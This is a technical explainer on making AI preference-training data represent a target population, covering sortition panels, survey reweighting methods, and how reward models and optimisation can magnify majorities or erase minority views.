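Bob and Ella compete for one seat, so their probabilities add up to 100%, and the lower of the two cannot exceed 50%. LEXIMIN therefore gives them 50% each. Alice, Ciara and Dan compete for the other two seats, so their probabilities add up to 200%, and LEXIMIN gives them 67% each. One lottery that produces these probabilities selects Alice, Bob and Ciara with probability 1/3; Alice, Dan and Ella with probability 1/4; Ciara, Dan and Ella with probability 1/4; Alice, Bob and Dan with probability 1/12; and Bob, Ciara and Dan with probability 1/12.

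A real pool allows too many panels to list, so the program starts with a few, finds the best lottery over those, and looks for the panel whose addition would improve the lottery most. It repeats the search until no new panel would help. On data from ten assemblies, Flanigan and colleagues found that this took between one second and 67 minutes. In the largest pool, the British one with 1,727 volunteers, an equal lottery would have given each volunteer a 6.4% chance. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%.

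LEXIMIN also gives people with the same recorded attributes the same probability of selection, so an organiser cannot use it to favour one of them over another. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers helped convert the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines drew the winning number live. Volunteers could work out their chance of selection by counting the panels that included them. For example, someone on 47 of the 1,000 panels had a 4.7% chance.

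However, the tolerance in the quotas can leave a scarce group with fewer seats than its proportional share. In the running example, members of A have the lowest inclusion probabilities, so LEXIMIN gives A as many seats as the quotas allow. A panel of 200 therefore always has 146 members from A and 54 from B, although B's proportional share is 60. Expected support for X is then about 61%, compared with 59% in the population. To avoid this, a developer would have to raise B's lower limit.

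*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing the panel as randomly as the quotas permit. Its algorithm gives the same result as drawing panels at random until one satisfies the quotas, but is much faster. This would not help B either. A random draw of 200 from the pool contains about 20 members of B, so the draws that satisfy the quotas would nearly always have 54 or 55. Another rule, Minimax, limits the highest selection probabilities to reduce the incentive to lie about a scarce attribute, but according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), it often leaves many people with no chance of being selected.

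### Training a model on a panel's preferences

Sana and colleagues used LEXIMIN to train language models in two ways. Under the Hard Panel method, they drew one panel of 145 raters and trained only on those raters' comparisons. Under the Soft Panel method, they kept the whole pool and weighted each rater by inclusion probability. If Lᵢ is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons and πᵢ is that rater's inclusion probability, the two methods minimise

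Hard Panel: (1/145) × the sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members

Soft Panel: (1/145) × the sum of πᵢLᵢ over everyone in the pool

Averaging each rater's loss first means that a panel member who made 100 comparisons counts no more than one who made ten.

The researchers compared both methods with training on the full pool and on US-Rep, the American sample that PRISM's creators had matched to the census on three attributes. In every case they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model not yet trained to follow instructions, with direct preference optimisation for 3,538 updates. They repeated the experiment with two smaller Llama models.

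To compare the models, the researchers used a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions, 40 for each clause. Each model answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each question five times, with the answers shuffled each time. Each score below is the average number of the other four models that a model beat.

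| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Average score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the model trained on the full pool, the Hard Panel model won 61.8% of judgements (95% confidence interval 60.2–63.4%) and the Soft Panel model won 52.0% (50.6–53.4%). The Hard Panel model beat the US-Rep model 57.6% of the time. The order was the same for the two smaller models, and the Soft Panel's lead over the full pool doubled from 0.038 points with the smallest model to 0.076 with the largest.

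### Why the Hard Panel did better

Sana and colleagues concluded that representative feedback moves a model towards the values of a representative public, but the raters' demographic mix may not fully explain their results. Rater i has probability πᵢ of being on the panel, so averaging the Hard Panel objective over every panel the lottery might draw gives exactly the Soft Panel objective. Both methods therefore aim at the same demographic mix. If the mix alone had produced the improvement, the two models should have performed about equally well, but one won 61.8% of judgements against the full pool and the other won barely more than half.

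The methods minimise the same objective, but training on a small sample can still produce different models. That difference would come from the sample or the training process, since the demographic target is the same.

The researchers drew only one panel for the main experiment, and those 145 people may have been an unusually helpful group by chance. The confidence intervals do not account for this possibility, because they reflect variation among the judge's rankings, not among panels.

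Every model received the same number of updates, which meant two passes over the full dataset but about 20 over the Hard Panel's data and 12 over US-Rep's. Models trained with more passes scored higher. Llama's base model is not a fluent chat assistant, so seeing the same good answers many times might have taught it to respond better on any subject, regardless of whose preferences they reflected.

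Sana and colleagues partly addressed this concern. The models trained on less data had changed more during training, so the researchers retrained them with fewer updates to match the amount of change. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep shrank only from 0.341 to 0.315, so the size of the changes is unlikely to explain the result. Repetition could still matter, because even the shorter training took the Hard Panel model through its data about 12 times and the US-Rep model about seven times, compared with two for the others.

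Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's sliding scale adds some noise. Sana and colleagues treated any difference in score, even a single point, as a preference. Raters who used the slider more carefully would supply better training data, whatever their demographics, and a panel of 145 could easily have contained more of them than usual.

Training on the full pool gave the most active raters more influence. Both panel methods removed that imbalance and also corrected the demographics, so part of the Soft Panel's two-point advantage may come from giving raters more equal influence rather than from correcting the demographics.

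Another difficulty is that the quotas described American adults, but only 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to PRISM's US study group. Another 27 came from the British group and the rest from elsewhere. A married, employed Protestant in Britain could fill a place intended for an American with the same attributes. The researchers accepted this so that the panel could be larger. Yet this mostly non-American panel produced a better score on an American constitution than the US-Rep sample did, which is hard to explain if the method worked by capturing American views.

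GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the responses, so no Americans judged the answers, either. Its repeated rankings agreed well with one another, but this shows only that it was consistent. It may have favored clear writing or a cautious tone more than the people who drafted the constitution would have. Length doesn't seem to have been a major factor, as the longer answer won only 53.7% of the time.

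A more decisive experiment would recruit several panels by quota and several of the same size at random, then train a model on each panel's ratings in the same way. If the models trained on quota panels did better on average, demographics would be the likely reason.

A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a second preference dataset and tests other panel sizes and weighting formulas. It describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gave the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. Developers should therefore try both methods on their own data before discarding most of it.

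### What a small minority gains

Quotas can guarantee that a minority is represented even when the pool of raters is skewed against it, but a very small group may still get only a few seats. Suppose a panel has 145 seats and each group's number of seats must be within 10% of its proportional share. A group that makes up 2% of the population gets exactly three seats. A group that makes up 1% is due 1.45 seats, and no whole number is within 10% of that, so the organiser must round the figure or give up the quota.

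Three people reveal little about a group's views. If the group is evenly divided on a question, all three will agree one time in four, making the group look unanimous. If only 10% of the group prefers answer X, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three does, and support for X will then appear to be a third or more.

The standard error of a percentage estimated from m randomly chosen people is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true share. For an estimate of B's support for X based on the 54 members of B on a panel of 200, the standard error would be about four percentage points. For an estimate based on three people from an evenly divided group, the standard error would be 29 points.

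Including a group's members on the panel also does not guarantee feedback on the subjects that matter to that group. The Hard Panel's members supplied about 40 comparisons each, so a group with three raters would contribute about 120. PRISM participants chose their own topics, so those 120 might include none on the question where the group disagrees with everyone else.

Selecting a panel can discard minority feedback that a developer already has. The panel of 200 leaves out 46 of the pool's 100 members of B. Including all 100 would reduce the standard error of the estimate from four points to three. A developer could include them by enlarging the panel to 370, or by setting B's quota above its population share and giving each member of B less weight in training.

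The Soft Panel method needs no lottery because it keeps every rater who has any chance of selection. If the quotas cover only one attribute and must be met exactly, the method gives groups the same relative weights as post-stratification, which divides each group's share of the target population by its share of the pool. In the running example, each member of B would count 3.9 times as much as each member of A.

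## Reweighting feedback already collected

A developer who has already collected feedback can keep all of it and change how much each rater counts. The standard method is post-stratification, which comes from survey research and gives every rater in a group the same weight.

In the running example, dividing population share by pool share gives each member of A a weight of 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78 and each member of B a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. The weights still add up to 1,000, but B's 100 raters now account for 300 of that total, and support for X falls to the population figure of 59%.

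### Applying the weights in training

The developer divides each rater's weight evenly among the comparisons that rater made. If rater i has weight wᵢ and made Nᵢ comparisons, Sana and colleagues multiply the training loss on each comparison by wᵢ/Nᵢ, a rule they describe as "one person, one voice". A member of B who made ten comparisons then contributes ten losses weighted 0.3 each, and a member of A who made 20 contributes 20 losses weighted about 0.04 each.

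Without this division, post-stratification can fall well short of its target. If each member of A makes two comparisons and each member of B makes one, the weighted totals are 1,800 × 0.78 ≈ 1,400 for A and 300 for B. B then has about 18% of the influence instead of 30%, and support for X is 68%.

A model learns from small batches of comparisons. Sana and colleagues divide the weighted losses in each batch by the sum of that batch's weights to keep the size of each training step steady. Only the ratio between weights then matters, but very small batches can weaken the correction. With one comparison per rater and eight comparisons per batch, 43% of batches would contain nobody from B, so A would have all the influence in them. B's share of the influence would average about 25%, compared with about 29% for batches of 64.

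### When the full cross-tabulation is missing

Post-stratifying on several attributes at once requires the population share of every combination, and enough raters in each. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), who describe Meta's open-source survey-weighting software *balance*, warn that when very few people fall into a combination, their weights can be enormous. Raking requires only the population shares for each attribute separately. It adjusts the weights to match the first attribute, then the second, and so on, and repeats the cycle until the weights settle.

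Suppose the developer wants to correct the pool for education as well as group. Half of the population has no degree, but only 310 of the 1,000 raters lack one. The first step gives A and B their weights of 0.78 and 3, which raises the share without a degree from 31% to 33%. The second step multiplies the weights of people without a degree by 1.52 and everyone else's by 0.75. Education now matches the population, but B's share has risen to 31.6%. The third step returns B to 30% and leaves education within 0.2 points of its target. A few more rounds remove the remaining difference.

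The result can still be wrong for combinations of attributes. In the table, 80% of B's population has no degree, compared with only 40% of B's raters.

| Raters | Number in pool | Population share | Share after raking | Weight from raking | Weight from full cross-tabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, degree | 630 | 44% | 37% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| A, no degree | 270 | 26% | 33% | 1.21 | 0.96 |
| B, degree | 60 | 6% | 13% | 2.12 | 1.00 |
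| B, no degree | 40 | 24% | 17% | 4.33 | 6.00 |

Both attributes match their targets, but members of B without a degree have 17% of the weight instead of 24%. Raking preserves the pool's link between group and education, which is weaker here than in the population. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raked weights to study a subgroup when the full cross-tabulation is available.

A quicker method calculates a separate ratio for each attribute and multiplies the ratios together. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) did this with weights for age and gender, education, area of residence and income, in a survey of 6,174 Koreans used to test how well language models reflect Korean opinion. People aged 60 and over made up 19.96% of the population but 11.47% of the respondents. When attributes overlap, the method can overcorrect, because no step rechecks the earlier corrections.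 In the example above, it would put B at 31.8% and people without a degree at 52.3%.

Propensity weights suit cases with many attributes, or with continuous ones such as income. The developer combines the pool with a reference sample of the population and fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that uses a person's attributes to predict the probability p that they came from the pool. The person's weight is (1 − p)/p. Suppose group is the only attribute, the pool has 900 members of A and 100 of B, and the reference sample has 700 of A and 300 of B. Then p is 900/1,600 for A and 100/400 for B, so the weights are again 0.78 and 3.

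The flexibility of propensity weighting requires individual records for the population, not just totals, and it may bring little benefit. In a Pew Research Center study, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested several methods on more than 30,000 interviews with people who had joined online survey panels. They reported that propensity weighting was never more effective than raking.

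Another method, multilevel regression and post-stratification, helps when some combinations of attributes contain only a few people. As *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) describes it, a researcher fits a model that estimates the average answer for each combination, then averages those estimates, weighting each by the combination's share of the population. The model can use answers from similar people to make the estimate for a small group more stable. However, the method produces an estimate for one question at a time rather than a weight for each rater, so a developer cannot insert the result directly into the training loss.

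All of these methods rely on population figures, which vary with their date and source. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million fictional Korean profiles with official statistics on sex, age and province. Subgroup shares differed by up to 1.81 percentage points from the April 2026 resident register, but by at most 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Differences of this size matter little when a group is 20 points short, as B is, but they could matter for a group that makes up 2% of the population.

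### Effective sample size and clipping

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With population weights, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.78² + 100 × 3²), or about 692. The 1,000 raters therefore give roughly the same precision as 692 equally weighted raters.

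| Weighting | Weight of each A rater | Weight of each B rater | B's share | Support for X | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10% | 73% | 1,000 |
| Population shares, capped at 2 | 0.78 | 2 | 22% | 64% | 858 |
| Population shares | 0.78 | 3 | 30% | 59% | 692 |
| Two equal groups | 0.56 | 5 | 50% | 45% | 360 |

The formula assumes that weights are unrelated to opinions, so it is exact here only on questions where A and B split the same way. On the question of X and Y, it overstates the error. An effective sample of 692 implies a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, but calculating the error group by group gives 1.3 points, because most people within each group agree.

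Weights give B's raters more influence without adding any information about B. The estimate that 10% of B prefers X rests on 100 people and has a standard error of three points, whether each person counts once or five times. Weights do change how far one person can move the result. A member of B who switches from Y to X raises overall support for X by 0.1 points without weights, 0.3 points with population weights and 0.5 points with equal groups. Ten careless raters in B could shift the population-weighted estimate by three points, and anyone who falsely claimed to belong to B would count three times. Collecting more comparisons from the same 100 people would cover more subjects, but making this estimate more precise would require recruiting more members of B.

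Clipping reduces the loss of effective sample size by capping the weights. Sana and colleagues mention it as an option when a few raters hold much of the total weight, and Meta's software trims large weights automatically, then rescales the weights to keep their sum the same. In the running example, a cap of 2 raises the effective sample size from 692 to 858, but it also lowers B's share to 22% and raises support for X to 64%, about a third of the way back to the uncorrected figure.

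That loss falls on the people underrepresented in the pool, since they have the largest weights. In the full cross-tabulation above, members of B without a degree have a weight of 6. A ceiling of 3 would cut their share from 24% to about 14% and leave the other groups' weights in the same proportions to one another. A developer who clips weights should therefore publish each group's share after clipping, because the model was trained to match those shares.

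### What happens in a trained model

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested post-stratification on models that detect offensive language and hate speech. Its method, PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication), copies judgements instead of weighting the loss. It multiplies the weights by a constant to bring them close to whole numbers, rounds them, and includes each judgement as many times as its rounded weight.

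The researchers started with 3,000 tweets and 12 real judgements of each. From these they simulated a population divided equally between lenient raters, who were five to 30 percentage points less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and strict raters, who were five to 30 points more likely to. A representative dataset had six lenient and six strict judgements per tweet. A second dataset omitted three of the strict judgements, leaving six to three, so the post-stratification weights were 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75 for lenient raters and 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5 for strict ones. Multiplying by 4/3 turned these into 1 and 2, so the third dataset included every strict judgement twice. A fourth dataset had nine lenient and three strict judgements per tweet, to separate the effect of imbalance from that of having fewer judgements.

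Eckman and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa five times on each dataset. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of raters who called it offensive. For the unbalanced datasets, this gap grew as the two types of rater disagreed more, but with the duplicated judgements it stayed close to the gap for the representative dataset. The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between datasets.

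In the running example, weighting changes the level of support for X but not the winner, so a test that measured only which answer wins would detect no change. A developer who checks reweighting with accuracy alone could wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

For hate speech, duplicating judgements improved neither calibration nor accuracy across the full set of tweets. On 360 tweets where 40–60% of raters saw hate speech, the adjusted model did about as well as the representative one, and there were signs that both beat the unbalanced models. Eckman and colleagues suspect the overall result was poor because raters had applied the label in only 16.7% of cases. This is discouraging for minorities, because the harms that matter most to them may also be rare in the data.

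PAIR's success on offensive language came under favourable conditions. The researchers knew the population shares exactly, and group membership was the only systematic difference between raters. They also drew each dataset only once, so differences between the five training runs reflect chance in training but not in who supplied the judgements.

Weights can also stop working if training goes on too long. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after enough passes through the data most of the models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A language model learning to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly. Penalising large parameters restored part of the effect,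 but how much depended on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights.

The likely reason is that a large network can eventually fit every training example, so it doesn't have to fit some worse in order to fit others better. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and ten each of two others. Without weighting, the network could tell the two rare digits apart only at about step 183, but with weighting it had learned all four digits by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods reach the same final result.

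Neither study weighted raters, and preference data differs in that it can contain choices that conflict. If a member of A prefers X to Y and a member of B prefers Y to X, no single set of scores can fit both choices, so the weights continue to matter. But raters often judge different pairs of answers. Most comparisons for InstructGPT had only one judge, and PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. A large model trained on such data for long enough might memorise every choice, regardless of its weight. Sana and colleagues made only two passes through their weighted data, which should have limited this problem.

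### Whether participants resemble the rest of their group

Post-stratification uses the 100 members of B in the pool to represent everyone in B. This assumes that, among people with the same recorded attributes, the decision to take part is unrelated to their opinions. If that is false, weighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose 40% of B as a whole prefers X, but only 10% of those who signed up do. True support in the population is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. The raw pool's figure of 73% is five points too high, while the weighted figure of 59% is nine points too low. In this example, weighting increases the error whenever more than a third of B prefers X.

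People who volunteer to work with AI may well differ from those who don't. In a survey for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), respondents said whether they would join a research panel that combines people with AI. Those likely to join had more positive attitudes to AI than those unlikely to join (an average score of 3.63 against 3.13), leaned further to the political right and were more often men. The two groups did not differ in education, so weighting by education would not have corrected the skew in attitudes to AI.

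Mercer and colleagues measured how much weighting reduces error in surveys of online volunteers by comparing the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The unweighted results were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and no weighting method reduced this below six. The choice of attributes mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the usual demographics removed another 1.4 points on average, while complex statistical methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points. On questions about political engagement, where the unweighted error was 22.3 points, weighting on demographics alone removed 2.9 points, and weighting on the political attributes as well removed a total of 11.7.

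Increasing the number of volunteers interviewed from 2,000 to 8,000 narrowed the margin of error but left the average bias at 6.3 points when the researchers raked on both sets of attributes. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a starker case from India in 2021. A weighted online survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated how many adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose, with an average error of 37%. A survey of about 2,700 people had an average error of 14%.

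Developers collecting preference data should record the characteristics that affect both who becomes a rater and how raters judge answers. Eckman and colleagues recommend identifying these from social science research before collecting the data. Attitudes to AI are an obvious candidate, but weighting by them would also require a good survey of those attitudes in the target population. Developers may not be able to ask raters about their attitudes afterwards if the raters are no longer available.

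Weighting also cannot represent people who had no chance of taking part. If a group has no members in the pool, there is nobody to give a larger weight. The gap can be harder to notice when every demographic category has respondents. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) warns that raking a sample of AI users to match all adults would introduce bias, because older users would be given more weight to represent older people who do not use AI.

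### Over-represented answers

A dataset with too many answers of one kind can skew the reward model even when the raters match the population perfectly. The standard method ranks answers like a Borda count, by how often each is preferred to the others on average, so the ranking depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

Suppose a representative pool of raters compares X and Y with each other and with a third answer, Z. X wins 59% of the choices against Y and 60% against Z, for an average of 59.5%. Y wins 41% against X and 75% against Z, for an average of 58%, so X ranks first. Now add a near-copy of Z that everyone judges in the same way. X's average is still about 60%, but Y's rises to (41% + 75% + 75%) / 3 ≈ 64%, which puts Y first. The ranking has changed even though no rater has changed their mind, and giving raters different weights would not address the cause.

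In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard reward model is sensitive to near-copies in this way and proposed weighting answers by how distinctive they are. Their method represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. For example, answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last one is added, the two copies have a combined weight of 0.42, and the others fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The method multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both answers. Procaccia and colleagues proved that a sufficiently close copy then has almost no effect on the scores.

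They illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. On average, the standard reward model scored descriptions of romance highest, but after the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, it scored those about art highest. The weighted version gave similar scores with and without the copies.

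The researchers built this dataset to show the effect, so it does not indicate how common the problem is. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, while in practice a newly written answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers first. Resistance to copies would also make it harder for someone to change the ranking by submitting many variations of one answer.

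A developer could apply both corrections by multiplying the rater's weight by the weights of the two answers. But the correction for answers assumes that every rater gives similar texts similar value, which could hurt minorities. For example, two replies about college admissions might be almost identical except that one mentions the Pell Grant. A measure of textual similarity could treat them as near-copies, although the difference matters greatly to students from poorer families.

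## What a single reward model does to a minority view

With population weights, 59% of the feedback still favours X, so the reward model and the training that follows it still disadvantage the 41% who prefer Y.

### Ranking answers by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers in the dataset. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

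Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training adjusts each answer's score until no small change would reduce the loss. At that point, the win rate that the model predicts for an answer y, averaged over its opponents z, equals its average win rate in the data:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda count of y

The left side is the same function for every answer and rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The equation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry. All three assumed that one set of scores had generated all the choices, but the theorem also covers raters who disagree.

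With only two answers, the one most people prefer has the higher Borda count. With three or more, the Borda ranking can differ both from majority rule and from the ranking by average value, as in this example from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Each Borda count here is an answer's win rate against the other two.

| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% |
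| Q | 3 to 90% of raters, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| R | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

Most raters prefer P to Q, and P's average value is more than twice Q's. The reward model still ranks Q first, because 90% of raters prefer Q to R and only 60% prefer P to R. A rater's influence depends on where they rank an answer, not on how much they value it, so someone who values P at 10 counts the same as someone who values it at 4 and ranks it in the same place.

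In this case the rule helps a minority, since the 40% who get nothing from P receive Q instead. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and note the standard criticism that it rewards blandness. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) illustrates this with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have a higher average value than medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count, though only narrowly, winning 50.3% of their comparisons.

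The same failure to account for strength of feeling can badly hurt a minority. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer one answer and 10% find it deeply offensive. The alternative is worth 0.5 to everyone, while the offensive answer is worth 1 to the majority and −10 to the minority. Its average value is −0.1, yet it wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists majority dissatisfaction and "minority erasure" among the failures to expect from this kind of training.

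Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count and average value produce the same ranking if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Random carelessness might meet these conditions, but they fail when an answer offends one group and pleases another.

The ranking also depends on which answers the dataset contains. Shirali and colleagues examined how often this might matter, using preferences estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared as an opponent could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

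Before training the reward model, some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. P would then come first in the table above. In the running example, the data would always record a win for X, whether its support was 59% or 99%.

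### How optimisation magnifies a majority

A majority of 59% gives X a lead of log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36 points. Since the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where β sets the penalty for drift, the odds of X against Y after training are

old odds × (0.59/0.41)^(1/β)

This holds for both reinforcement learning and DPO. If the starting model is equally likely to produce X and Y, the trained system produces X with the following frequencies.

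| β | Raw pool (73% prefer X) | Population weights (59%) | Two equal groups (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 67% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 97% | 12% |

At β = 1, the system's answers match the division of opinion. At β = 0.1, population weights raise Y's share from about one answer in 21,000 to one in 39, but the 41% who prefer Y would still see it less than 3% of the time. Weighting the groups equally gives Y a 55% majority, which training then magnifies.

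Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. Without the penalty, the best policy gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. The problem persists even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, because the penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model rather than the spread of opinion. A starting model that favours X by 90% to 10% would give X 93% of the time after training with β = 1.

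Developers often stop training before it reaches the best policy, so the real effect may be smaller than these figures. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early cannot remove the bias entirely because the target itself is biased, so they propose changing the target. Their method, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a bonus equal to −log π(answer), which is larger for answers that the policy rarely gives. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), so X appears 59% of the time regardless of the starting model.

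A version of the method adapted to ordinary text reduced a measure of the gap between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But if the reward model misrepresents a minority, a policy that matches it more closely reproduces the error. A single score also hides disagreement, which is one reason for using distributional reward models.

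### How much average utility training can lose

If standard training can ignore strong preferences, it may produce a system that serves people poorly even on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss against the best policy a developer could train if they knew everyone's utility, meaning how much each person values each answer. Distortion is that policy's average utility divided by the average utility of the policy trained from comparisons, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that training could deliver as little as half of the achievable average utility.

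Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Everyone has the same value of s, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. They analyze one prompt at a time and assume unlimited data and a policy that can take any form within a fixed distance of the starting model.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose s is 4.6, so that someone choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. Let 19% of people value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority rejects it only 61% of the time. A therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so no method can identify A as the best answer from such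 data, although its average utility is 2.3 times that of the others.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Standard training, including DPO | At least about s, at most on the order of s² | Can grow exponentially with s |

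These approximations apply when s is large. The exact bound for the first two rows is (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ), or 2.34 when s is 4.6. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee by avoiding a reward model. It searches for a policy whose answers people would choose at least half the time over those of any other policy within the same distance of the starting model.

The exponential loss for standard training comes from a mismatch between the data and the starting model. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gives inaccurate scores to the two answers that the policy can realistically choose between. Distortion has no upper limit if the developer can skew the choice of pairs to compare far enough.

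In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about a version of standard training that limits extreme scores. They proved that when the answers in the dataset have the same distribution as the starting model's answers, distortion grows only in proportion to s, as with Nash learning. When the distributions differ, distortion grows with the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Diverse preferences alone therefore do not usually make standard training fail on average, and a developer can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of answers written by the model about to be trained.

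High average utility can still leave a minority badly served. In the running example, with two answers and no limit on drift, Nash learning would give X every time because 59% prefer it. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient, and they leave fairness as an open question.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured the effect on groups using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They derived one comparison from each person's ratings, trained policies to choose a coffee, and tested them on other people's ratings. A single policy for everyone improved average satisfaction over choosing a coffee at random but made several groups worse off. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random choice. A policy that could serve different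 coffees to different groups lowered the worst-served group's average distortion to 1.08.

Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, which makes such losses easier to find. In a second test, an AI model playing different characters rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Nash learning did much better than random choice for the worst-served group, with a distortion of 1.36 against 1.74. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, so a policy that avoided them helped almost everyone.

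### When average reward can be recovered

A developer might want to train on the average of people's reward functions, so that strong preferences count for more, but anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to do this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two populations choosing between X and Y, where Y is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, X is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In the second, X is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Both populations split 50–50 between X and Y, so their comparisons look the same, but the average value of X is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to raters who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

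Knowing which choices came from the same person makes it possible to estimate how much raters' preferences vary. Suppose each rater judges X and Y twice. If everyone is unsure and chooses X 59% of the time, 35% of raters will choose X both times. If 59% always choose X and the rest always choose Y, 59% will choose X both times. Shirali and colleagues use this difference to estimate the variation, then add a correction to the DPO loss. Raters need not repeat a question, because a model can learn the pattern from pairs of different comparisons. The correction brings the policy closer to the one that maximises average reward but does not guarantee reaching it. Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment link each judgement to a rater, as this method requires.

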